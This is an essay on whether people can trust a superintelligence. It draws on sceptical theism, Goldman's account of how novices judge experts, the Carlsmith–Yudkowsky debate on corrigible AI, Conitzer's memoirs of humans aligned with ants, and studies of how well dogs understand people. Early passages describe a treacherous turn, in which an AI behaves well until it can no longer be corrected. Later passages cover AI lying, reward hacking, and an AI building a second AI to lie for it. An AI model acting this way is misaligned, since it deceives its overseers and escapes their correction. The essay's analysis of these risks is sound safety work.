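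Arbital illustrates this with an AI that programmers have trained to produce smiles. At first it can make people smile only by doing its tasks well. Later it discovers that it could tickle them, and later still that it could give them heroin. In simplified notation, let U measure what the AI pursues and V what people value, with V = 0 if nobody ever runs the AI. Let a be the option with the highest U among those available early on, and b the option with the highest U among those available later. A context disaster of this kind happens when

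V(a) > 0 but V(b) < 0.

The AI's aim never changes. People approved of its early behaviour because the only ways to score well on U happened to be good for them.

The AI in this story may also understand what its programmers would do if they saw it reach for the heroin. It then has a reason to behave well until they can no longer change it. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. Arbital adds that very intense optimisation might push some part of a system into unusual behaviour even without new options or deception.

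Testing catches some of these failures much better than others. If the AI is not deceiving anyone, programmers can give it a wider range of situations and watch for early signs, such as the tickling. If it is waiting for an opportunity, more tests of the same kind are nearly useless. A swindler who plans to steal your savings repays small loans as promptly as an honest friend does, so prompt repayment is almost no evidence of honesty. You would learn more by reading the swindler's diary, which is why some researchers want to look inside AI systems as well as at their behaviour.

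### Judging a being whose reasons are hidden

Philosophers of religion have long asked how people should judge a being whose reasons they may be unable to understand. William Rowe argued that people can find no good reason for God to allow some kinds of suffering, so there is probably no such reason. Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, proposed a condition that such arguments must meet. Roughly, people may say that something appears to be absent only if they can reasonably believe they would probably notice a difference if it were present. In later work, he gave the example of a doctor who sees no virus on a needle. The doctor has no right to say that the needle appears clean, because it would look the same with the virus on it.

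Wykstra argued that people should not expect to see God's reasons for allowing suffering, even if God has them. He compared the gap between God's wisdom and a human's to the gap between an adult's and a one-month-old infant's. An infant's inability to see why its parents allow a painful injection is very weak evidence that they have no reason. Philosophers now call this kind of position sceptical theism, because it combines belief in God with doubt about people's ability to see God's reasons.

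A calculation shows how little the infant should learn. Suppose you begin with even odds that a powerful agent has good reasons for what it does. If it has them, there is a 95 per cent chance that you would not see them. If it has none, you will certainly see none. After looking and finding nothing, your probability that good reasons exist should be

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49.

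Your belief falls from 0.50 to about 0.49. If the agent were a colleague whose reasons you would miss only 20 per cent of the time, failing to see a reason would lower your belief from 0.50 to about 0.17. The small fall for the powerful agent also fits Wykstra's later correction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, he came to describe his 1984 claim that evil is no evidence at all against God as "reckless".

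Small changes can add up. Suppose the agent did twenty puzzling things, and you had a 5 per cent chance of seeing a good reason for each, independent of the others. If you saw none, your confidence that the agent has good reasons would fall to about 0.26. But the cases are probably not independent. If you missed the reason for one action because the agent's thinking is beyond you, you will probably miss the others for the same reason, so twenty puzzling actions may give you little more evidence than one.

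Critics of Wykstra's principle include Justin McBrayer, who argues that good inductive evidence often fails this kind of test. Wykstra and Perrine defend the principle in *Foundations of skeptical theism* by separating the original condition from a deeper principle. The calculation above uses only the ordinary rules of probability, so it does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

By the same reasoning, people should not conclude that a superintelligence is hostile merely because it does something they cannot explain. They also could not conclude from its apparent kindness that it is friendly, if bad reasons would be just as hard to see. In both cases they would be left with roughly the opinion they started with. A believer may have independent grounds for thinking that God is good, and people who build an AI would need such grounds too, perhaps from how they trained it.

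People might hope to find grounds for trusting an AI by asking it, but *Sceptical theism and divine lies* (Wielenberg, 2010) raises a difficulty. If people cannot tell whether God has a hidden reason to allow terrible suffering, they also cannot tell whether God has a hidden reason to lie to them. Even loving parents sometimes tell their children that an injection won't hurt. Sceptical theists would then be unable to rely on anything for which God's word was their only evidence.

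McBrayer and Swenson answer that God would tell the truth if other things were equal. *Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response* (2013) reports their view that sceptical theism forbids only judgements about what God would do all things considered. This reply seems weak, because someone deciding whether to believe a particular statement needs to know whether other things are equal in that case. Segal replies in *Sceptical theism and divine truths* that Wielenberg's argument is less plausible than the sceptical theist's original one. *Sceptical theism and a lying God* defends Wielenberg against both replies and adds two new arguments for the same conclusion.

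The difficulty is worse for an AI than for God, because nobody defines an AI as perfectly good. But Wielenberg's argument concerns claims that rest on the speaker's word alone. Some of what an AI says can still be useful, because people can check it.

### How a novice can choose between experts

People already face a milder version of this problem whenever two experts disagree about something that they cannot judge for themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can have good reasons to trust one of them more than the other. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

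1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. whether other experts agree;
3. what third parties think of the experts, including their formal qualifications;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' past record.

Novices usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks novices can still learn something from how two experts argue with each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick and fluent answers may also be a sign of expertise, although he warns that a skilled debater can give them without knowing the subject. A superintelligence could presumably argue fluently for either side of almost any question, so its performance would only confirm that it was clever. Debate might be more useful if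 two AIs argued against each other, and researchers have tested this with weak judges.

How much evidence agreement between experts provides depends on how they reached their opinions. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. A second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if, given what the first expert believes, the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an AI endorses a true claim 90 per cent of the time and a false one 10 per cent of the time. If you start out 50 per cent confident in a claim, the AI's endorsement should raise your confidence to 90 per cent. Agreement from an equally reliable AI that reached its view independently should raise it to about 99 per cent. Exact copies that repeat the first AI's answer should leave it at 90 per cent,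 however many there are. Even systems from different companies may have learned from much of the same text and share its mistakes.

Qualifications have the same problem. People trust them because experts have examined the candidate, but human examiners can only set exams they can mark. If they ask another superintelligence to mark the exam, they need to know whether it is independent and honest.

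Interests are often easier for outsiders to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Novices could likewise ask who built an AI and who profits from its advice. They would learn about the company's interests, but the AI might have aims that the company does not know about.

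Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence of whether to trust them. Judging an expert's old answers can take as much expertise as judging new ones, but a novice can check some of them, because a statement that is out of a novice's reach at one time can be easy to check at another. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if the people checking them have no idea how the calculation works.

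This test loses less of its value than the other four when the expert is a superintelligence, because it depends on whether the novice can check the answer, not on how far the expert's reasoning exceeds the novice's. Vingean prediction works the same way. People can calculate Elo ratings from the results of games without understanding a single move.

But a record of correct answers shows that an expert knows the subject, not that the expert is honest. An AI could predict a thousand eclipses correctly and then lie about the one question on which lying would give it power. Dogs, too, have sometimes trusted people who had been kind to them and later were not. A record is also no help with a decision people can make only once, if they can't tell whether the advice was good until it is too late to change course.

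### Do safe motives have to be human-like?

If people cannot verify everything an AI does, much depends on what motivates it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that motives produced by anything like current methods would be disastrous in a superintelligence. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

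1. Current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high ratings in training.
2. The world that an AI with such drives would most want is one that people would find almost worthless.
3. A superintelligence would be able to take over the world and bring this about.
4. So a superintelligence built with current methods would do so.

Carlsmith has some doubts about the first step. AIs learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty early, and these concepts may come to shape their motives. He calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, whether or not people actually have them. An AI that wanted only paperclips would qualify if its idea of a paperclip matched ours. But he thinks it quite plausible that the motives of powerful AIs will be strange even in this sense, and his main reply allows for that.

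Carlsmith's reply depends on what kind of AI people are trying to build. A "sovereign" AI pursues its own idea of a good future and accepts no correction, so a small error in its values could be catastrophic. A "corrigible" AI follows instructions, lets people correct it or switch it off, and refuses opportunities to seize power. Carlsmith argues that a corrigible AI's motives are good enough if they make it refuse dangerous actions in the situations it will actually meet, even if they are not exactly right.

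Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI would not necessarily go wrong. Two honest people would disagree about some bizarre hypotheticals, yet you could trust both with your money. Image classifiers make strange mistakes but are often reliable on new photographs of cats. Carlsmith suspects that a slightly wrong concept does much less harm when an AI uses it to sort acceptable actions from unacceptable ones than when the AI tries to maximise it. An AI with an odd idea of cats might recognise nearly every real cat and still produce something very strange if asked for the most cat-like image possible.

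Yudkowsky and Soares also think corrigible AI is a better near-term aim than sovereign AI, but they expect attempts to build it to fail. One reason, which Carlsmith concedes is a problem, is that people will want AIs that pursue difficult long-term goals, and an AI that is good at this may find ways around its own scruples. If it refuses to lie, for example, it may look for a way to take power without technically lying. Making the rule absolute might leave the AI so focused on avoiding anything that could count as a lie that it would be useless for anything else.

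*Foom and doom 2* extends the objection by comparing a rule that does not rest on caring about results to a person's disgust at picking up insects. That person may be happy to have someone else pick them up, and might choose to get rid of the disgust if it became an obstacle. Similarly, an AI with a mere aversion to lying might build a second AI to lie for it. Carlsmith lists this as one of the things a corrigible AI would have to refuse to do, but listing it does not show how to train an AI to refuse.

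The evidence for his optimism comes mostly from present systems. He observes that their good behaviour often carries over to new situations, and that up to November 2025 the AIs that misbehaved were mostly pursuing goals people could recognise, such as finishing a task. This is a fair reply to the claim that strange motives must always lead to disaster, but it is weaker evidence about an AI whose options people cannot list. Researchers know that a classifier is reliable on new photographs because they can see which ones show cats, but they could not tell whether a schmonest AI had correctly sorted a plan as incomprehensible to them as an air conditioner would have been in the eleventh century.

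Carlsmith's argument is therefore most convincing for AIs of intermediate ability, whose work people can still check and whose opportunities to seize power they can restrict. He says so himself, and hopes that such AIs will help researchers find safer ways to build more powerful ones. He thinks relying on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motives might work, but calls it "extremely dangerous".

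## A thought experiment: what if ants had aligned humans?

Suppose researchers built a superintelligence that did whatever people asked. People would still have to decide what to ask for. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (Conitzer, 2025) considers whether they could say anything sensible about options they cannot conceive of.

Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, so the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses an analogy with ants. He imagines that ants somehow came to decide what humans should do, and writes short memoirs by humans who serve them under seven rules. Because readers know about fungi and planets, they can see what the ants are missing.

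"Aligned" here means that the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what a well-informed human would call good care. Conitzer chooses this strict meaning because people who talk about aligning AI usually hope to keep some control over what happens rather than leave everything to the machine's judgement.

Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* divides the alignment problem into a normative part (which values an AI should have) and a technical part (how to give it those values). Conitzer sets the technical part aside and assumes that each kind of alignment is feasible. He also leaves out whether the AI would want to obey and whether obedience would be good if the AI's own welfare matters, and he mostly leaves out whether it would take instructions too literally. He excludes brain implants and other ways of enhancing human minds,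 so the ants in the story are not enhanced either.

### Seven rules for serving ants

| Memoir | Rule the humans follow | AI proposal it stands for | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | An AI that carries out set tasks and does nothing else | Humans never develop medicine, and a disease destroys colonies |
| 2 | Act freely to gain the satisfaction of killing anteaters near colonies | An AI that maximises a reward | Humans breed anteaters and release them beside colonies |
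| 3 | Study anything, but help only in the old ways | An AI that copies demonstrations, or that may not act on theories people cannot understand | Humans identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
| 4 | Study anything, but only give the ants information | An AI that only answers questions | Humans cannot explain infection to ants |
| 5 | Act on any theory, but only in ways that ants can recognise | An AI that may take only actions people recognise | Humans lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal |
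| 6 | Do anything except change the ant hill and other sacred things | An AI that protects a fixed core of what people care about | Humans fill the galaxy with defences for ants that can never leave Earth |
| 7 | Do what ants would want if they understood what humans do | An AI that infers people's preferences from their behaviour | Humans disagree about what ants would want, and there may be no answer |

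In the first memoir, the humans all obey. They love the ants, hate anteaters and do their jobs well. When colonies start to collapse, the humans keep helping the survivors and are not especially troubled. The rule they follow covers only what ants had already thought of, which did not include studying disease.

Giving the humans more freedom leads to the anteater farms, which cover much of the land. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before the humans can kill them. This saddens the humans, but on average the farms produce the most satisfaction. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. In many stories about reward hacking, such as the one about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, people could have foreseen the result. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms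 to them afterwards. Conitzer expects that people might likewise never find out what a superintelligence had done to them.

The next three rules prevent the farms by restricting what the humans may do, but each leaves the ants to die of the fungus. Under the rule that allows study but no new kinds of help, the humans gain free time when the colonies collapse, which they use to learn more about the world. Under the advice-only rule, they can tell ants where predators are, but some ants cannot escape even with the warning. Conitzer's example of this approach is "Scientist AI", a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The rule about recognisable actions might not even prevent the old abuse, since humans could lead ants towards an anteater so that they can kill the anteater at the last moment.

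All three rules restrict the means the humans use, but the ants' interest is in the result. An antifungal can save a colony that has no concept of one. This suggests fixing only what the humans must protect and leaving the means open, roughly as the sacred-concepts rule does. The humans in that memoir guard against new diseases, meteorites and volcanoes, and they plan to move the Earth as the sun ages. The ants are safe, and Conitzer grants that some readers may find this acceptable.

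He has two main worries about it. One is that the whole universe ends up serving a single species on a single planet. He warns that readers may feel this too strongly, because the humans in the story stand for machines. A limit on resources would help, but the ants could hardly set one in planets because they do not know what a planet is. The other worry is that the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different ant hills. A fixed list of sacred things cannot show which changes its makers would have welcomed. The list may also include things that do not exist. For example, some people care what happens to ghosts, and an AI that knew there were no ghosts would not know how to respect that wish.

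### What would an ant want if it understood?

In the last memoir, humans try to avoid these problems by asking what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. The narrator is a junior engineer on a spaceship that will carry ants at close to the speed of light. Time passes more slowly on board, so the travellers will see other colonies develop quickly. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, about seven years would pass at home for every year on the ship. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has concluded that ants would probably want this. The Council long ago gave up asking them directly and now relies on their behaviour and what little they can communicate, but its members disagree about how to interpret either.

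People who try to learn an AI's goals from human behaviour have a similar difficulty. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people intend or value. But more evidence would help the Council only if there were a fact for it to discover, and Conitzer doubts that there is. An ant that could understand space travel would have to be very different from an ant. His doubt can be developed into an argument:

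1. An ant could have an opinion about spaceships only if someone gave it a far more powerful mind.
2. There are many ways to turn an ant's mind into such a mind, and the results would want different things.
3. Nothing about the actual ant determines which of these minds speaks for it.
4. So there may be no single answer to what the ant would want.

The third step is more convincing for ants than for people. A four-year-old has no opinion about pensions, but it makes sense to ask what she would want, because children normally grow into adults who have one. Ants never grow into beings that understand physics. People also change their minds as adults, through learning and argument, which gives some idea of which changes they would accept, but perhaps not enough. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* points out that different ways of extending human concepts to new cases may lead to different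 verdicts. People may want an AI to extend them in "our" way, even if that way is not objectively correct and nobody can say exactly what it is.

Philosophers discussed idealised preferences, the preferences a person would have under better conditions, long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Murphy (1999) quotes a version by Peter Railton, in which a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. This wording avoids confusing what the idealised person would want for himself with what he would want for his actual self. An ant with a physicist's mind might want to read physics journals, but it would not necessarily want an ordinary ant to want the same.

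Connie Rosati raised two objections to accounts of this kind in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which opens by describing their ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" over all the lives a person might lead. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates the first objection with an adviser who has more empathy than the person being advised. That person may not care what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. The second objection is that perhaps nobody could appreciate every possible life. Someone who fully appreciated both a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity might have no stable character from which to prefer either.

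Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such an adviser is impossible. He also suggests a weaker standard that Rosati might accept, namely what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. The adviser would then remain recognisably the same person. But this standard could not be used to evaluate spaceships for ants, or options for people that are permanently beyond them.

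*The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis that responds to Rosati, proposes counting a person's ideals among her motivations. On this view, her idea of the kind of person she should be can help determine what is good for her. This is another advantage people have over ants, which presumably have no such ideals.

### The case for idealised preferences

Yudkowsky (2004) offers a more practical defence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposes that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this can reasonably say that Fred wants box B.

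Yudkowsky also considers a Fred who is a hunter-gatherer and has never heard of computers. This Fred is at a great "distance" from any future Fred who could design an AI, and might find some of the future Fred's wishes incomprehensible. But he still would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is. People can therefore have wishes that apply to things for which they have no concepts. In the same sense, ants that avoid being eaten may already be against anteater farms.

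Yudkowsky then distinguishes advice to act from advice not to act. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive can understand. He thinks this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. Where people's future wishes are hard to predict, the AI should leave options open. A young AI that finds the wishes too uncertain or contradictory should ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

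Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that an AI should ignore matters where people's idealised wishes would differ. For example, the AI should stop a machine from turning people into paperclips but let people choose their own pizza toppings.

Under these rules, the Council would close the anteater farms, treat the fungus and cancel the spaceship. Almost any version of an ant would presumably object to the farms and the fungus, but the spaceship is a specific plan that depends on one disputed interpretation. This result is better than any the first six rules produce, and it doesn't require fully working out what an enlightened ant would want. The ants would miss some opportunities, but Conitzer allows that people might settle for such limits as long as they acknowledge them.

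The weakness is that somebody still has to work out what nearly all the idealised versions would reject. No ant can review the Council's decisions the way a court can review a legal guardian's. Arbital considers the proposal much too difficult for a first superintelligence. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that it requires solving the entire problem of extrapolation, and that it would allow an AI to deceive people if their idealised selves approved. The paper proposes fixed minimum standards, including accuracy and honesty, because almost any set of goals depends on them. Honesty would do little for ants, because nobody can explain a farm to them, but it could help people with anything they can understand.

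*Positive Alignment* (2026) moves away from idealised preferences in another way. It aims to support many human goals while people develop and use AI, without assuming that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. This approach fits a world of many AI systems and users better than a world with a single superintelligence whose options nobody else understands.

### Smaller gaps that researchers may have in mind

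Conitzer does not think his memoirs make existing alignment research pointless. He suspects that many researchers, sometimes without noticing, are thinking about an AI that is less far above people than people are above ants. He describes five possibilities.

AI might surpass people only modestly, understanding every subject about as well as a talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute to decisions, with effort and help. Conitzer doubts that AI's advantage would be so small, because humans appeared so recently that he finds it implausible that they are already close to the limit of intelligence. He also suggests that quantum physics may be near the edge of what people can comprehend, since they have made little progress towards an intuitive understanding of it in a century. But as Vlerick and Boudry's distinction implies, people can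 represent and use a correct theory without finding it intuitive.

A machine could also be extremely dangerous without being better than people at everything. Conitzer imagines one that rapidly releases an organism that kills everyone, but cannot develop new scientific theories or keep itself running for more than a year. He finds this more realistic than a machine that is slightly better than people at every subject. Another machine might imitate people very well with little understanding, and cause harm through speed and scale or by gradually weakening something that society depends on. Alignment methods that fail when the gap is as large as the one between ants and humans could still prevent these disasters.

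An AI that is not superintelligent might be able to build one that is. People might want to stop it, or they might hope it would help them align its successor. Conitzer thinks such an AI would probably know little more than people do about how things look to a superintelligence. This is a problem for Carlsmith's hope that AIs of intermediate ability will help make more powerful ones safe.

The last possibility is an AI that far exceeds people intellectually but has no access to what it is like to be human. Conitzer compares it to a scientist who knows everything about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, and so does not know what it is like to see red. People would then have information the AI needed and might be able to keep supplying it. He admits that his ant analogy works badly here, because humans do have experiences of their own.

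Conitzer thinks the methods researchers can test today are generally the least likely to work for the kind of AI in his memoirs. He still considers them important because less powerful systems could also threaten human survival.

### Why the answer may depend on moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. If it is true, a superintelligence might discover moral facts better than people can, and people would not need to give it instructions about options they cannot imagine. If it is false, no such facts can guide the AI when its instructions are incomplete, so mistakes in the instructions matter more.

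Even if moral realism is true, the AI would have to find the right answer and act on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral insights, and that an AI might recognise those insights without following them. People would also have to accept the result. Conitzer asks whether they would be willing to let humanity gradually die out if the right thing to do were to fill the universe with a society of lizards.

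Moral realism therefore replaces the question of what ants would want with the question of what is right. The Council might also replace the original question by deciding to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. Conitzer observes that this would reflect the Council's ideas about what is good for ants more than anything the ants wanted.

Arbital describes a position that tries to connect the two questions. On this view, when a person asks what is right, the answer is what an idealised version of that person would want. An AI could then investigate morality even if no moral facts exist independently of minds. But this works only if there is an answer to what the idealised person would want, and Conitzer questions whether there is one for the ants.

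Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every well-posed problem in philosophy. He adapts the term from "NP-complete" in computer science, where an efficient method for any one NP-complete problem would give an efficient method for a whole class of problems. His examples, moral realism and first-person experience, support the weaker claim that alignment depends on some very hard philosophical questions. The comparison also gives a reason for hope, because computer scientists working on NP-complete problems usually stop looking for a fast method that always works but often find one that works reasonably well.

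### Where the ant case is unfair

A single coherent story is enough to show that a rule can fail even if everyone follows it, and Conitzer's stories do this for several rules that might have seemed safe. The stories cannot show how likely a superintelligence is to be as far above people as people are above ants, and do not prove that every possible rule would fail. Conitzer says he may have missed a better approach and would be interested to hear of one.

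The ants in the story also lack three things that people have. The first is a language for talking about what they do not know. A person can say "find out what is killing us and stop it" without knowing what a fungus is. People can also ask an AI to warn them before it does something unfamiliar, to wait for an answer, or to let them change their minds. Such requests do not remove the problem, because human words may not clearly apply to the AI's options. If the only cure for a disease replaced most of the patient's brain, it would be unclear whether the AI had carried out a request to cure the patient.

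Ants also have no science. In the advice-only memoir, the fungus kills them because nobody can ever explain infection to them, but people did learn about it. If Deutsch is right that people can understand any explanation with enough time and help, an AI that only gave advice could eventually explain everything that mattered, though its explanations might come too late in an emergency. If human understanding has permanent limits, the story applies to whatever people can never understand.

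Finally, ants had no part in designing humans. This matters for the Council, though Conitzer says it does not matter for his purposes because he is interested in what alignment would look like, not how it came about. An AI that learns from human writing has a long record of what people have wanted and regretted, and of how they have argued about what they ought to want. The Council can only observe ants and communicate with them a little. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting and becoming chief with a computer scientist who cares about an abstract question in computing. Their concerns are far apart, but people have written down much of the history that connects them, while no such record connects ants to spaceship engineers.

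The story is too optimistic in assuming that the humans always follow the rule, which the designers of a superintelligence could not count on. Dogs are a closer comparison than ants, because a dog can make some of its wishes known to its owner.

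## What dogs understand of people, and how they have fared

Unlike Conitzer's ants, dogs can be tested, and researchers have tested thousands of them. Dogs have depended for at least 15,000 years on people whose plans they cannot follow. They are the best available evidence of how much a weaker mind can learn about a stronger one, and of what happens to the weaker mind when it learns only a little.

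### Following a pointing finger

In the most common test, an experimenter hides food in one of two containers without letting the dog see which, then points to the one with the food. A dog that ignored the experimenter would choose correctly half the time.

A set of experiments from 2002 made this test famous. Eleven dogs and eleven chimpanzees watched a person reach towards the right container, look at it and mark it with a wooden block. Nine of the dogs used this help reliably, but only two of the chimpanzees did. The researchers then gave seven dogs and seven wolves, all raised by people, three signals: pointing, pointing while looking, and pointing while looking and tapping the container. As a group, the dogs beat chance with all three signals, and the wolves with only one. Dogs and wolves did equally well when they only had to remember where they had seen someone put food. Puppies that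 had grown up in a kennel, with a few minutes of human contact a day, followed human signals as well as puppies that lived with families. The researchers concluded that domestication itself had given dogs a talent for reading people.

Later results complicate this. In *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, four-month-old dogs followed a brief point from a distance better than chance and wolves of the same age did not, but adult wolves did as well as adult dogs. Dolphins and seals have never been domesticated, yet *In what sense are dogs special?* cites a review in which bottlenose dolphins and a grey seal followed human points more successfully than any other animals. Experience seems to matter too, since shelter dogs do relatively poorly. *Cooperative communication with humans evolved to emerge early* compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies and found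 that the dogs were more attracted to people and better at reading their gestures. Domestication may have given dogs an early interest in people, which may then help them learn to read human gestures through daily life.

A much larger test found a much smaller effect. *ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Stevens and colleagues, 2023) tested 704 dogs at 20 sites and analysed the results of 455; most of the dogs left out had not finished. The dogs chose correctly 53 per cent of the time when the experimenter made eye contact and said the dog's name before pointing, and 52 per cent when the experimenter cleared their throat and avoided eye contact instead. Both figures are reliably above the 50 per cent expected by chance, but only slightly. Most of the dogs seem to have paid little attention to the pointing, and 78 per cent clearly favoured one side.

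The kind of pointing probably explains much of the difference. The experimenters in *ManyDogs 1* pointed briefly, across their bodies, and without looking at the food. Dogs did better in *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions* (Bräuer, Bender and colleagues, 2026), which tested hunting dogs in Germany, Madagascar, Mongolia, Peru and Vanuatu. The German dogs, for example, chose correctly 76 per cent of the time. Free-ranging dogs in India also follow human pointing, so the skill does not depend on living in a Western home.

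Researchers still disagree about whether a dog takes a point as information, as an order, or just as a hand in a place where hands often have food. An earlier experiment, which Espinosa and colleagues describe, favoured the first interpretation, because dogs followed a point only if the person made eye contact. The tiny difference between the two conditions in *ManyDogs 1* does not support that interpretation. *Domestic Dogs Use Contextual Information and Tone of Voice* (Scheider, Grassmann and colleagues, 2011) reports that dogs searched for longer in a setting where they had found food before, and when the person spoke in a high, informative voice instead of a low, commanding one. So dogs do not follow a point automatically, even if they do not understand it as a person would.

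### When a human signal misleads

Paying attention to people can also make a dog perform worse. In a 2009 study by József Topál and colleagues, an experimenter hid a toy behind one screen several times as a dog watched, then hid it behind a second screen. If the experimenter had been calling the dog and making eye contact, the dog often went back to the first screen. Dogs made this mistake less often when the experimenter hid the toy without addressing them. Human infants made the same mistake, but hand-raised wolves mostly went where they had seen the toy go.

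*Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs' understanding of human referential communication* also reports that calling for a dog's attention can lead it to make less efficient or wrong choices. One explanation is that the dogs took the hiding game as a lesson about where to search. Learning from someone who knows more than you do is usually sensible, but these dogs already had all the information they needed and would have done better to ignore the person. An adviser can cause this kind of mistake without lying, simply because the weaker party has learned that following the adviser usually helps.

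### Learning words

Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004), in *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog*, tested a border collie called Rico, whose owners said he knew the names of more than 200 objects. The experimenters put ten objects at a time in a separate room and had the owner ask him to fetch two of them. Rico could not see anyone while he searched, so he could not pick up hints from people's faces or posture. He brought the right object 37 times out of 40, when guessing would have produced about four correct choices.

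The researchers then put one new object among seven familiar ones and had the owner ask for it by a name Rico had never heard. Rico brought the new object in seven of ten sessions. Kaminski and colleagues concluded that he had worked out what the name meant by excluding objects whose names he knew. Critics replied that he might just have liked new things. Researchers later tested whether a dog called Bailey had attached a new name to a new object, which is harder than picking out the unfamiliar object, and she repeatedly failed.

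Another border collie, Chaser, had far more training. Pilley and Reid spent four to five hours a day for three years teaching her the names of 1,022 objects (*Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents*, 2010). Every month they tested her on random sets of 20, with the objects in one room and the trainer in another. She fetched at least 18 of the 20 correctly in all 145 tests.

Some psychologists suspected that a dog hears "sock" as an order to fetch the sock, and does not understand that the word refers to an object. To test this, Pilley and Reid combined three commands (take it, touch it with a paw, touch it with the nose) with the names of three toys. Chaser had never heard these combinations. The experimenter gave the instructions from behind a screen, and three judges first watched the video without sound, so they did not know what she had been told to do. Chaser did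 the right thing to the right toy in all 14 trials. A random guess had a 1 in 9 chance of being right, so the chance of guessing right 14 times in a row was about one in 23 trillion. She also learned the word "toy", which covered the objects she was allowed to play with, though they looked very different from one another. This required her to learn a distinction that people had made, but nothing suggests that she knew why some things in the house were forbidden.

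Dogs that can rapidly learn many object names, as Rico and Chaser did, are rare, according to *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs*. Most dogs tested on fetching objects by name do about as well as they would by guessing.

Typical dogs may still know more than they show. Elsevier's *Your dog understands more than he or she shows signs of* describes a 2024 study in which 18 owners said the name of a toy their dog knew, then showed the dog either that toy or a different one. Electrodes on the dog's head recorded its brain activity, which differed depending on whether the toy matched the word. This suggests that the word had led the dog to expect a particular object. The dogs did not have to choose or fetch a toy, so the result did not depend on their willingness to do so. The researchers thought the dogs connected each name with one object, not a category, according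 to IFLScience's *Dogs can understand nouns and link words with objects in their minds*. Human infants, by contrast, understand that a word such as "ball" covers balls they have never seen.

Many dog owners now use soundboards, sets of buttons that play recorded words. *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?* (Bastos, Evenson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether dogs understand these words without other cues. In the first experiment, with 30 dogs, a researcher covered the buttons with coloured stickers. A second researcher pressed one without knowing which word it played, while the owner wore a sleep mask and headphones. People who did not know the word then watched the dog on video. In the second, the owners of 29 other dogs either spoke the words or pressed the buttons.

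After a word for play, the odds that a dog would do something connected with play, such as going to its toys, were about seven times the average across the three kinds of word. Words for going outside had a similar effect. Words for food had no clear effect, perhaps because the dogs had already eaten or did not expect a meal at that hour. The dogs responded as well to a stranger as to their owners, and as well to speech as to buttons. FluentPet, a company that sells soundboards, employed some of the researchers, but the precautions against giving the dogs hints were good. The experiments show that ordinary pets can connect a few words with what usually happens next.

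### What dogs can tell people

Dogs also need to be able to communicate with people. A professional trainer taught a dog called Sofia to press buttons to ask for walks and play. *Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations* reports that pets taught by their owners also press pairs of buttons, in patterns that are neither random nor copied from their owners. Researchers are still investigating whether a dog pressing a button means what its owner thinks it means.

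Dogs can communicate without buttons. Bräuer and colleagues tested whether a dog could show its owner which container held food when only the dog knew. An owner who guessed would be right 25 per cent of the time. The table compares the results with those of the pointing test, in which the dog had to understand a person.

| Country | Dogs that followed a human point correctly | Owners who found the food from their dog's behaviour |
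|---|---|---|
| Germany | 76% | 56% |
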